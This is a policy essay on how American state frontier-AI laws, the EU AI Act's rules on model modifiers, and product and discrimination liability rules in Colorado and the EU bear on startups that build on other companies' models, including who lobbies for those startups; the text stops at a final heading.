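American frontier laws put almost no direct duties on a company that only builds on somebody else's model. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. An Illinois law takes effect the same day, although many of its duties begin a year later, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three regulate companies that train frontier models. They can burden a startup that rents such a model only indirectly, if its supplier responds by raising prices, withdrawing models or adding contract terms.

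### Whom the state laws regulate

The laws define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained or begun training such a model and "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The firm a16z dislikes compute thresholds and prefers this kind of revenue test.

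Large frontier developers have to do most of the work. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and tell the state about risks from their internal use of models. A smaller frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The basic facts are close to those in the fact sheet that Perault proposed as an alternative to heavier disclosure laws. New York's RAISE Act sets fines only for large frontier developers. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee called SB 53 "very light-touch". That seems right for a startup that trains its own frontier model.

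The affiliate rule could be a problem for startups with rich owners, because an affiliate's revenue counts towards the developer's. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* warns that affiliates could include major investors. The law counts only companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share its owner, so a venture fund with a minority stake would not usually count. A company that takes over a startup does count, so SpaceX's revenue is now added to Cursor's. That would matter if Cursor trained a frontier model of its own.

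A large bank with a customer chatbot falls outside SB 53's definition if it has not used 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model. Some lawyers have described the law as broader than this. Glassman, in *California's SB 53*, writes that it covers any company with revenue above $500 million that "trains, fine-tunes, or deploys a frontier model", which might mean the bank needs a safety framework. A bank that followed this advice would pay for compliance it didn't owe. Startups would fall below the revenue threshold even on Glassman's reading.

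### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose models on the model's "provider", but does not define when a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes one. Under guidelines the European Commission (2025) issued in July 2025, a modifier becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

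The European Commission chose a ratio because training on the same extra data takes more computation when the model is larger, so a fixed number would have been harder on companies that modify large models. The Commission expected few companies to reach the threshold at first, and its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a spokesperson told journalists that companies making small changes should not be "unduly burdened".

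Composer 2 looks like one of the exceptions. Cursor apparently used about three times as much computation as Moonshot, or nine times the threshold. Its duties as a provider would normally cover only its modification. It would have to document what it changed, adopt a copyright policy for the data it added and publish a summary of that data. But if Kimi K2.5 counted as a model with systemic risk, Composer 2 would too. Cursor would then have to notify the Commission, assess the severe risks of the modified model and reduce them.

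A startup may not know *T*, because many makers keep it secret. If the startup can't estimate it either, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> for any other general-purpose model. The second figure can make a startup a provider just because its supplier kept *T* secret. Suppose a maker used 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and a startup modifies the model with 10<sup>23</sup>. If the startup knows or can estimate *T*, the threshold is 2 × 10<sup>24</sup>, and the startup is at 5% of it. If it can't, the threshold falls to about 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup>, and the same modification uses three times that amount.

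A company can also become a provider without modifying a model. If a maker supplies a model outside the EU and clearly excludes its use in the EU, a customer that builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU counts as the model's provider. The customer would then have to document the model's training without having seen it. It would probably choose another model instead, so the rule mostly reduces its choice of suppliers. Still, this is the clearest way the EU's rules for model makers can directly bind a company that only builds on models.

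Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) point out in *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* that the guidelines also don't bind courts. They want a rule in the Act itself, with the one-third test as a useful indicator. For changes below that threshold, they suggest that a company could check whether it had made the model riskier, for example by training it on biased data.

### A startup that fine-tunes a frontier model

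Suppose a startup with $5 million in annual revenue fine-tunes a model that took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. The fine-tuning takes 3 × 10<sup>23</sup>, a thousandth as much.

| Test | Threshold | The startup | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, California and New York | 10<sup>26</sup> operations of its own | 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | Not a frontier developer |
| Revenue, California and New York | $500 million | $5 million | Could not be a large one |
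| EU, original compute known | 10<sup>26</sup>, a third of the original | 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | Not a provider |
| EU, original compute unknown | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | Not a provider |

The startup reaches 0.3% of the threshold in the two main compute tests and 9% of the threshold in the EU's fallback test. At the chip speed that Appenzeller quotes, its training would take 100 chips about nine days. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, this would cost about $42,000, while reaching 10<sup>26</sup> operations would cost about $14 million. Real training runs are slower and would cost more, but the ratio would be similar, so a company does not cross these thresholds by accident.

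The American definitions can be confusing because they count later fine-tuning along with the original training run when classifying a model as a frontier model. The startup's version took 3.003 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in total, so it may well be a frontier model even though the startup is not a frontier developer. California and New York avoid the problem because they base developer status on how much computing power the person "has used".

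Illinois's wording is less precise. The version of the bill on the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* page, from before the governor signed it, covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". The natural reading is still that the person must have used that much computing power, but a lawyer could argue that the base model's training counts toward the total. If a court agreed, the startup would have to publish the basic facts and report critical incidents. It would not need a safety framework or the yearly audit, which apply only to large frontier developers.

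Fine-tuning through an API may make the EU's duties even less likely to apply to the startup. The Commission's guidelines say that control over the weights may help determine who modified a model. If the weights never leave the maker's servers, the maker might count as the modifier.

### What suppliers might pass on

Complying with the EU's model rules appears to cost little compared with building a model. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, estimated that the European Parliament's draft would cost a maker between 0.07% and 1.34% of the capital needed to build the model. The estimate used cautious assumptions, allowing for five full-time staff for three months at San Francisco salaries and a second outside evaluation after the model failed the first.

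If a maker raised its prices by the full 1.34%, a startup that paid $4,810 a month for GPT-5.2 would pay about $64 more. The increase would probably be smaller, because building a model is only part of the cost of serving it and a maker may have little reason to pass on a fixed cost. But the estimate concerns a draft of the Act, and it covers evaluations, documentation and quality management but not liability or delays, which could cost startups much more.

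In the best-documented withdrawal of a model, Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days because of a federal export-control directive, not a state frontier law. SB 53 allows a maker to publish its report on the day it releases the model, and no state agency has to approve the release. New York comes slightly closer to requiring a licence. A large frontier developer may not operate a frontier model there without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs, though a company with $500 million in revenue should be able to do both.

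New contract terms are a more plausible burden. In *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*, Peltz and Lawrence (2025) told businesses that most would escape direct regulation but might be affected through "vendor diligence and risk management expectations". For startups, this could mean more questions from customers about their suppliers, and from suppliers about how they use the models. This was a prediction by lawyers, made a year before the law took effect.

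Incident reporting gives makers one reason to add such terms. California allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, so makers will want customers to tell them about incidents quickly. However, these incidents are rare by definition, and include deaths or injuries after somebody steals a model's weights, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the laws define as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. A startup that sells hiring software would have to read the reporting clause but would probably never use it.

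There is little evidence of such effects since SB 53 came into force. Engine expects in its 2026 briefing that model makers will pass on their costs but does not estimate how much, and Peltz and Lawrence give no figures either. From January 2027, California agencies must report each year on incidents, whistleblower disclosures and whether the law's definitions need updating, but their reports need not cover prices or contract terms.

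A 1% price increase caused by frontier rules would be hard to detect among much larger price changes that have other causes. Moonshot's newest model in July cost five times as much per token as the one it sold in January, and Californian law had nothing to do with the difference.

### Where the €300,000 figure came from

Industry groups have cited much higher costs of regulation, but for a different kind of rule. DIGITALEUROPE's joint statement of November 2023 gave a figure of "well over €300,000" for a 50-person company, which it attributed to "the Commission's own data".

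The figure most likely comes from a 2021 study for the Commission's impact assessment. CEPS, a Brussels think tank that worked on the study, estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain (CEPS, 2021). A quality management system is a company's set of procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. The first-year total would be €264,400 to €401,400. The numbers fit, but the link is an inference because DIGITALEUROPE's statement does not show its calculation.

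CEPS published these details to correct another think tank, the Center for Data Innovation, which had told small businesses to expect costs of up to €400,000. CEPS made two objections that also apply to DIGITALEUROPE's figure. A company pays the full amount only if it doesn't already have a quality management system, and the draft Act required such a system only from providers of high-risk AI systems. The €300,000 is therefore a cost of selling a high-risk system, such as hiring software. A startup that builds a marketing tool on a frontier model would not pay it. Dropping every EU rule on foundation models would not remove the cost for startups that sell high-risk systems.

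There was also a dispute about whether the estimates should count the system at all. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Commission staff called counting it "misleading" because most companies that make AI systems already had one. That may be true of a medical device maker, but it is much less likely for a seven-person startup, so the larger estimates may be closer to the truth for new companies in high-risk fields.

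Later estimates vary widely and mostly concern high-risk products too. DIGITALEUROPE has since put the cost for a company of about 50 people at €320,000 to €600,000, plus up to €150,000 a year, according to Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry*. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* cites a German AI Association study that puts the yearly cost at €300,000, most of it for certification. That amount is similar to DIGITALEUROPE's first number, which is the cost of bringing a product to market rather than a yearly cost.

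The consultancy Intellera (2022) produced very different cost estimates for the same company depending on the method it used. Pellegrino's *The AI Act* explains that the modelled company had 150 employees and €23.2 million in revenue. Intellera put the cost at about €4 million when it calculated costs as a share of the AI market's value. The estimate fell to €229,444, about a seventeenth as much, when Intellera looked at the company's actual work and assumed help from publicly funded test centres, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *The AI Act*. Intellera said that its model still needed testing against real companies.

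### What companies told interviewers

For the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, Hacker and colleagues conducted 15 interviews in September and October 2025 and held a workshop with 15 participants. The German AI Association, which lobbies for AI companies, supported the study. The researchers chose a wide range of participants, from small companies to BMW and SAP, and included civil society groups that defended the Act. A sample chosen this way can show what kinds of problems companies have, but not how common they are, and the study gives no average cost.

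Most of the complaints were about high-risk products. Companies could not tell whether their systems were high-risk, and banks and medical software companies said the Act repeated rules they already followed. In its proposal to amend the Act, the European Commission similarly warned that missing standards and guidance for the high-risk rules could significantly raise compliance costs.

The interviews also show why general statements about burden should be read with care. Maria Zerhusen, head of research at the recruitment software company Empion, said that compliance was "virtually impossible" for smaller companies. But when she described Empion's own preparations, she said the requirements were "by no means unfeasible" and that documentation had always been part of good engineering there. Both statements may be sincere, since Empion had started early and other small companies had not, but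 a lobbyist could quote either one without the other.

Some of the burden came from customers. Tiplu, a German company, sells a tool that uses a large language model to help doctors write medical letters. The tool is not a medical device. Tiplu's head of compliance, Doreen Soeder, said that hospitals had begun to require in their tenders that a product meet all legal requirements that might apply, now or in the future. No startup can honestly promise that its product will meet laws that don't exist yet. A manager at Jungheinrich, which makes forklift trucks, said that large suppliers such as Microsoft took their obligations seriously, but saw "major deficits" among smaller vendors. A startup can lose sales because of such doubts even when it has no legal obligations to meet.

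A few complaints did concern the rules for general-purpose models. BMW asked who would be responsible for the copyright strategy and cybersecurity disclosures once a company had fine-tuned a model beyond the threshold, since only the original maker could provide them. The Commission's guidelines partly resolve this by limiting the modifier's copyright duties to the data it added. The problem remains for models with systemic risk, where the modifier takes on the full safety duties.

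A small legal technology company worried that adapting a model for each country might count as creating a new model each time, and that it would lose a transition period as a result. The one-third test should rule that out for ordinary fine-tuning, but the company was still unsure months after the Commission had published the test. Lawyers charge for advice on such questions even when the worry proves unfounded.

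The same company said it had "no real insight" into how open-source models were trained, which made compliance extremely difficult when it used them in high-risk products. The Act partly causes this problem by exempting open-source models without systemic risk from the duty to give technical information to companies that build on them. Hacker and colleagues would limit that exemption to small and medium-sized makers. They also found that the duty in Article 25 to help later providers in the chain does not cover makers of general-purpose models. Article 25 also requires a model's maker and the seller of a high-risk product that uses it to agree in writing on what information the maker will supply, but a startup whose supplier breaks that agreement has only a contract claim.

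## Who should be liable when a product built on a model causes harm?

One lawsuit can bankrupt a startup even if no frontier law applies to it. If the startup's product injures someone or wrongly causes them to lose a job, liability law determines whether the startup pays all the damages or shares them with its customer and the model's developer.

### Dividing a $10 million judgment

In a negligence claim, the injured person has to show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. That is hard when the mistake happened during a model's training, where outsiders couldn't see it. Strict product liability removes part of the difficulty, because the injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless.

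American courts haven't settled whether software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go ahead in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over the suicide of a boy who had become attached to a chatbot. The judge also let the boy's mother sue Google as the alleged maker of a component. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

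Once a court finds more than one company liable, it needs a rule for dividing the loss. Suppose it awards $10 million to people harmed by a startup's product. The startup has $1 million and no insurance, while its model supplier can pay the full award. The court assigns 40% of the fault to the startup and 60% to the supplier.

If each company owes only its own share, the startup owes $4 million and the supplier $6 million. Under joint and several liability, the victims can collect the full $10 million from either company, and whichever pays more than its share can ask the other for the difference. One company may also have agreed to cover the other's losses, which is called an indemnity. This agreement doesn't bind the victims, so it only moves the cost between the companies afterwards.

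| Rule | Startup pays | Supplier pays | Victims go without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the startup is liable | $1 million | Nothing | $9 million |
| Each owes its own share | $1 million | $6 million | $3 million |
| Joint and several liability | $1 million | $9 million | Nothing |
| Own shares, and the startup indemnifies the supplier | $1 million | $5–6 million | $3–4 million |
| Own shares, and the supplier indemnifies the startup | Nothing | $10 million | Nothing |

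(In the fourth row, the result depends on whether the victims or the supplier get to the startup's $1 million first.)

The startup goes bankrupt in every row except the last. A promise from its supplier matters far more to a company this poor than the choice between the second and third rows. Joint and several liability mainly shifts $3 million of the loss from the victims to the supplier, which is why consumer groups want it and large technology companies oppose it.

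A richer startup has more at stake. With $8 million, it could pay its own $4 million share and stay in business. But if the supplier were a foreign company that no American court could reach, joint and several liability would leave the startup owing all $10 million.

A small startup also has an indirect reason to dislike the rule. The supplier's bill rises from $6 million to $9 million only because its customer is poor, so a supplier that expects this may require small customers to buy insurance, or refuse to serve them in risky fields such as medicine.

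### A supplier to some and a customer to others

Startups and model makers agree on who should be liable when a third party misuses a product. If a criminal uses a startup's writing tool to defraud pensioners, both the startup and the model maker want the law to hold the criminal liable. Both would benefit from a16z's proposed presumption that users are responsible for what they prompt.

Model makers and the companies that build on their models disagree about who should be liable when nobody has misused anything. If a hiring product gives lower scores to older applicants because of a pattern in the model's training data, the employer and the startup that sold the product would both want the model's maker to be liable.

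But the startup is also a supplier to the employer. A rule that makes suppliers liable for hidden faults would help the startup in a dispute with the model's maker but hurt it in a dispute with the employer. Application-layer companies may therefore oppose a rule that seems designed to help buyers like them, as some did in Colorado.

### What Colorado regulated

Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, became law in 2024. It was meant to prevent discrimination when companies use AI in "consequential decisions" such as those about jobs, loans, housing and health care. Developers and deployers both had to take reasonable care, and the attorney general could seek up to $20,000 per violation. The act doesn't regulate frontier models and has no compute threshold.

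In the dispute, legislators had to decide how to divide a loss along the supply chain. Attempts to regulate frontier models, including California's SB 1047 and a September 2026 Senate draft on a duty of care, raise the same question.

In this law, a "developer" is a company that makes or substantially changes the system behind a decision, whether or not it trains a foundation model. A startup that sells hiring software is a developer, and the employer that uses the software is a deployer. In *SB 189*, Rice (2026) compares the 2024 law with its replacement and notes that the original had no clause on how developers and deployers would share liability under existing discrimination law.

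Governor Jared Polis signed the Act with reservations and asked for changes. An attempt to amend it failed in spring 2025. David Stauss, a privacy lawyer quoted in Andrews's *Colorado AI Act faces potential changes in special legislative session*, said this was partly because developers and deployers couldn't agree who should be responsible for how a model is used after release. Polis then put the law on the agenda of a special session that August.

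### The August 2025 session

The Act's main sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, introduced a replacement bill, SB 4, that included joint and several liability. In the version that the Colorado General Assembly published with committee amendments, a developer and a deployer would share liability for any violation of law that the deployer's use of the system facilitated. This would have overridden the state's normal rule, under which defendants generally owe only their own share.

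A developer could avoid joint liability by proving that the deployer had misused the system, that the developer had taken all reasonable steps to prevent the misuse, and that the misuse was either unforeseeable or specifically forbidden in the developer's documentation. Deployers had no equivalent defence for faults in the software they bought. The bill entirely exempted developers who gave away all their components under open terms, so an employer using free software might have had nobody to share liability with.

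Rodriguez told a committee on Thursday 21 August that deployers may not know everything about the systems they buy. The Sum & Substance's *Liability provision is newest obstacle for reform of artificial-intelligence regulations* describes his questioning of Adams Price, who chaired the board of the Colorado Technology Association. Rodriguez asked whether a developer should be liable if a customer used its unmodified system as intended and somebody was harmed. Price answered that "someone should have liability", but he didn't think both companies should. He didn't say which one should, but his reason was that developers have no relationship with consumers, which suggests he meant the deployer.

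The Colorado Chamber of Commerce publishes that news site, and Rachel Beck of the Chamber's foundation also testified. She said that developers and deployers both wanted to be responsible for the parts they controlled. This principle is sensible, but it doesn't settle who should pay when the company at fault has no money.

On Sunday Rodriguez offered an amendment that removed the developer's defences. By The Sum & Substance's account, a developer would be jointly liable if any one of three conditions held:

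- the deployer had used the system for its intended or advertised purpose;
- the deployer had used it in a way the developer intended or reasonably anticipated; or
- the deployer's own data and judgment had not materially altered the output.

A court would set each company's share, and a company that paid more than its share could recover the excess from the other. If meeting any one of the three conditions was enough to make a developer jointly liable, developers had a good objection. An employer could use hiring software as advertised but feed it biased records of past promotions, and the developer would still be jointly liable because the first condition was met.

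Rodriguez withdrew the amendment the same night to keep negotiating. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that leading Democrats told colleagues they had the framework of a deal, but that representatives of the largest technology companies complained they had been left out. By Monday morning the deal was falling apart, mainly over liability. Rodriguez replaced his whole bill with one that delayed the 2024 law from 1 February to 30 June 2026, and the Senate passed it 32 to 2.

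### Who had wanted what

Rodriguez explained that "business, consumer protection advocates, labor and educators came together," but big technology companies rejected the liability. His co-sponsor, Representative Brianna Titone, agreed and took her name off the bill. She recalled the companies' message as "Liability for us is the non-starter" in The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law*.

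He was probably right about the large technology companies but too generous about everyone else. The Chamber's president, Loren Furman, said the changes some groups wanted would have brought "higher legal risks for all businesses". Groups representing school boards and school executives welcomed the delay because they couldn't afford to comply by February. BSA said the proposed deal "fell short", according to the Kiowa County Press. BSA's members include Workday, which sells hiring software, so the opposition wasn't limited to model makers.

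The witness list in the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB25B-004* (2025) also suggests that the dispute was not simply between developers and deployers. Twenty-six people testified for Rodriguez's bill, mostly from consumer, disability, labour and civil-rights groups, and none represented a business. The startup lobby AIN, TechNet, the Colorado Technology Association and the school executives, whose members are deployers, all asked for amendments. The state's bankers were neutral. The witnesses testified about the whole bill three days before the Sunday amendment, so the list is only a rough guide to their views on liability.

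Amy Bhikha, of the governor's technology office, warned that joint liability, though intended to protect deployers, could expose the state to "substantial legal liability" if its vendors misused AI. In the worked example with the roles changed, a state agency that buys from a seven-person startup is the party with money, so it would pay for the startup's faults. Joint and several liability helps deployers that buy from Microsoft, but it can hurt those that buy from small companies, which they might eventually stop doing.

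All sides lobbied heavily over the bill. Simon's *Colorado's AI Act* cites an Axios count of more than 100 companies and organisations that hired about 150 lobbyists to influence it. Simon regarded the result as a defeat for the industry because the 2024 law survived intact with a short delay, but that judgement held for less than nine months.

### The law that replaced it

Polis formed a task force in the autumn of 2025, on the Chamber's recommendation. The task force's draft became SB 26-189 almost unchanged, and he signed it on 14 May 2026. The new law dropped the duty of care, the risk-management policies and the impact assessments. Deployers must now tell people when an automated system materially influences a decision about them, and explain the decision if it goes against them. They must also offer a human review where commercially reasonable. Developers must give deployers documentation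 on matters such as intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data.

Rodriguez sponsored this bill too, but unhappily. Woodruff (2026) reported in *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* that he told a committee "massive amounts of money" had gone into the issue. But he also said the bill responded to the Trump administration's different direction on AI, so he didn't attribute the bill entirely to lobbying.

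The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) takes the approach in the second row of the table. In a discrimination case, a court must divide fault between developer and deployer "based on their relative fault". The section that requires this creates no new joint and several liability. A developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the system as the developer intended, documented, marketed or contracted for.

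The law also voids any contract term that indemnifies a developer or deployer for its own discriminatory conduct. This protects startups from large employers that want them to cover the employers' mistakes, a problem similar to the one the German AI Association raised about large customers. It also stops startups from passing their own fault to employers. Either company can still buy insurance, and a developer that supplied the required documentation can still be indemnified against uses it never intended. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) advised companies to review their contracts with AI vendors immediately.

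Deployers and much of the industry accepted this. At the bill's hearing in May, the Colorado Technology Association, the hospital association and the school executives testified in support, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-189* (2026). The Chamber and AIN asked for amendments, though Furman praised the compromise.

The law gives a startup much less help against the company that made its model. The maker of a component counts as a developer only if the component is meant for use in a covered decision system. It doesn't count if another company builds the component in without the maker's actual knowledge, so a frontier lab has a reason not to ask what its customers are building. The law also doesn't cover general chatbots if nobody markets them for consequential decisions and their terms forbid that use. A lab can therefore avoid a developer's duties mostly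 through its terms and marketing, which leaves the startup as the only developer to share fault with the employer.

Dividing fault by intended use would work badly for frontier models. It is reasonable for hiring software, because buyers mostly use that software for hiring. But no lab intends its model to help with a biological weapon, and every lab's terms forbid it, so a developer would escape liability in the cases that frontier rules are meant to address, however poor its safeguards were.

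SB 26-189 is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but the attorney general may not be able to enforce it then. In April 2026, the model maker xAI sued over the 2024 law that SB 26-189 replaces. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the court barred the attorney general from enforcing either law until 14 days after it rules on xAI's request for an injunction. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that enforcement was still suspended in early October.

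In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) still asked, on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, that companies get twelve months to comply after the rules are final. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Neither that promise nor the court's order appears to prevent private discrimination lawsuits, so a court could divide fault under the new rule before the attorney general enforces anything.

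### One European directive withdrawn, another about to apply

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed two directives on liability. One of them, the AI Liability Directive, covered claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. A rejected job applicant could have used the directive to find out how the hiring software worked.

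The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no foreseeable agreement. Technology trade associations had argued that the AI Act and the new product liability rules made the proposal unnecessary. Consumer groups, including the European organisation BEUC, wanted AI liability rules and objected to the withdrawal. Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on the proposal, blamed industry lobbying. He argued that startups would also suffer because they would face 27 different national systems. His point about legal costs is fair, but the directive would also have made startups easier to sue.

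The other proposal became the revised Product Liability Directive, which is due to apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. BEUC supported extending strict liability to software, and technology associations resisted it, especially for software sold on its own. The consumer side largely won, as the directive treats software, including AI, as a product and allows courts to presume a defect when a company refuses to disclose relevant evidence.

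Suppose an exercise app injures a patient because the model inside it gives dangerous advice. Under EU law, the startup that sells the app is its manufacturer and can be liable for the injury. If the model itself was defective, its maker can be liable too, as the manufacturer of a component. The two are then jointly and severally liable to the patient, and neither can remove that liability by contract. In Colorado, technology companies defeated the same rule for discrimination.

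The directive leaves out much of what application-layer companies do. It covers death, injury, and damage to private property or data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss on their own. Only individuals can claim compensation, so a bank can't use it to sue a software supplier. The new rules would hardly affect the hiring startup, but a startup that sells medical or home products should probably check its insurance.

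Startups did get one concession. A small company that supplies software for another company's product can have the buyer agree not to seek to recover compensation from it. This helps a startup that sells to a carmaker, but not one that buys from a model maker.

Liability is harder to assign for open models. The directive exempts free and open-source software that its makers supply outside a commercial activity, and a company that builds such software into a commercial product is solely liable for the software's defects. Moonshot publishes its weights for free but also sells access to the same models, and a court might well consider that a commercial activity.

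Hacker and Holweg argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that a company that substantially modifies a general-purpose model becomes a manufacturer under the directive. They say the test for substantial modification should match the AI Act's test for a new provider. On that view, Cursor would be liable for the Composer 2 model as well as its own product, while a startup that did a little fine-tuning would be liable only for its product.

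They also suggest a practical way to find out who is at fault for a harmful output. If somebody keeps a copy of the original model, testers can give it the same input and see whether it makes the same mistake. Anyone can do this with open weights, but a startup that rents its model depends on the supplier to keep the old version available.

### What suppliers promise their customers

Since late 2023, the largest model makers have offered to indemnify business customers, almost entirely against intellectual property claims, typically that the model copied a protected work. These were the main standard terms in 2025, though model makers revise them often and large customers can negotiate their own.

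| Supplier | What it covers | Some of the exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, API and business plans | Infringement claims over training data and output | Output that the customer changed or combined with other products; ignored safety features |
| Anthropic, commercial plans | Infringement claims over training data and output | The customer's changes; combination with other technology |
| Google Cloud, listed AI services | Infringement claims over training data and output | Disabled filters or citations; use after notice of a claim |
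| Microsoft, Copilot and Azure OpenAI | Infringement claims over output | Disabled filters; failure to adopt required safeguards |
| Meta, Llama open weights | Nothing; the user indemnifies Meta | |

These promises have some value, because a copyright lawsuit could easily ruin a startup. But they don't cover injury, discrimination or lost data, so in most of the cases this dispute is about, they wouldn't lead to the outcome in the last row of the earlier table. The exclusions for combined products could also matter a lot to application-layer companies, since their business is combining a model with their own software. How much protection they keep would depend on whether the combination caused the infringement.

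For most other claims, OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms limited damages to roughly what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. The startup that spent $4,810 a month on GPT-5.2 would have paid $57,720 in a year. If it lost the $10 million case and sued its supplier under the contract, it could recover at most about 0.6% of the judgment. The cap wouldn't apply to the victims, who could still sue the supplier directly if the law gave them a claim.

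OpenAI's terms also required customers to indemnify OpenAI for claims about the applications they built. A startup that switches to downloaded weights to save money usually avoids that obligation, unless it chooses a licence like Meta's. But it gives up the copyright indemnity, unless its hosting company offers one.

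## Do the coalitions speak for the companies they name?

In Colorado, the American Innovators Network asked for changes to both liability bills on behalf of startups. The investors a16z and Y Combinator launched the network in 2025 with the companies Anyscale, Exowatt and Sourcegraph. Few small companies can send their own people to a hearing, so legislators probably learn what startups want mainly from groups like this one. These groups differ widely in who funds them and how many companies they can fairly claim to represent.

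### Who founded and pays for the groups

At its launch, the American Innovators Network (AIN) called itself "solely committed to representing America's Little Tech ecosystem". Its first director, Vanessa Day, was a vice-president at the consultancy Targeted Victory and had advised the Republican politician Paul Ryan, according to Axios. Jeremy Kudon, who had campaigned for policy changes in state legislatures, took over in April 2026.

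The American Innovators Network (2026) listed 31 partners when it announced Kudon's appointment. Three are investors or their programmes: a16z, Y Combinator and Speedrun, which a16z runs for new startups. The other 28 are companies, compared with about 5,000 in Y Combinator's network. a16z has invested in many of the 28, including all three founding companies.

Some of the companies are typical application-layer companies. Descript sells software for editing audio and video, and Slingshot AI sells a mental health product. Others are in different businesses. Skydio makes drones, Exowatt makes energy equipment for data centres, and Anyscale sells software for running AI across many computers. Scale AI supplies training data to model makers. It is also hard to count as Little Tech, since Meta paid more than $14 billion for 49% of it in June 2025.

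The list includes few of the established software firms that build on models, and it leaves out the many small companies that have never raised venture capital. A twelve-person firm that builds chatbots for local hospitals may grow steadily without attracting a venture investor, so it would have no investor to recruit it to a coalition.

AIN's members also appear where their membership is easy to miss. Creed's co-founder spoke at the Axios roundtable that AIN sponsored in June 2026, and Creed had been on AIN's list of partners since at least April.

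The Little Tech Association spoke for many more companies, nearly 200, when it wrote to the Trump administration about Chinese open models in July 2026. But signing a letter about one threat to their supply doesn't mean those companies agree with the association on other issues.

In 2022, ACT | The App Association confirmed to Bloomberg that Apple supplied more than half of its funding. ACT opposed AICOA, which would have weakened Apple's control over its app store. ACT's small members may well have agreed with Apple, because they sell through that store, but if they hadn't, ACT could not easily have supported the bill while relying on Apple for most of its budget.

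Engine is the most cautious of these groups about claiming to speak for others, and has written that nobody can credibly speak for all of Little Tech. Representation is less of a problem for the National Venture Capital Association, because its members are investment firms and it lobbies openly for them.

### Where investors and startups want different things

Critics argue that investors and large platforms use startups because legislators find startups more sympathetic. Corporate Europe Observatory has made a similar accusation about startups and the EU's AI Act. In AIN's case, the critics' best evidence is that Andreessen and Horowitz, the founders of its main backer, were using their own money to finance an election campaign on AI policy together with the president of OpenAI. During the same period, Kudon said that AIN would not let "the biggest players in the room" write the rules.

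The coalitions reply that small companies can't afford lobbyists and that somebody has to organise them. Luther Lowe, Y Combinator's head of public policy, told Axios that "six or so huge companies" could not be the ones dictating policy. If a lobbyist cost $240,000 a year (an invented figure), a startup that earns $5 million would spend about 5% of its revenue to hire one. If AIN's 28 companies split the bill, each would pay less than $9,000.

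A large investor pays for much of this work instead, as Olson's theory would predict. But there are at least two reasons to expect investors to ask for different things than the startups would ask for themselves.

One difference between investors and founders is how much risk they can accept. A venture investor holds stakes in many startups, expects most of them to fail, and makes its money from the few that become very large. It could reasonably accept a legal rule that bankrupts one startup in twenty if the rule lets the others grow faster, but the founder of the bankrupt startup has no other companies to make up for the loss. Founders should therefore care more than their investors about insurance, indemnities and a clear limit on what they might owe.

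In addition, a16z owns shares in both OpenAI and startups. If a startup makes its supplier pay for a defective model, the money mostly moves between two holdings of any investor that owns shares in both companies. Such an investor would gain more from a rule that puts the loss on somebody else. The presumption of user responsibility that a16z proposes fits that incentive, although there are also respectable arguments for it.

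Investors and startups mostly agree on pre-emption, because fifty different state laws are a nuisance to both. A legislator could therefore trust the coalitions more on startups' views of a national standard than on their views of liability.

### Lobbying records

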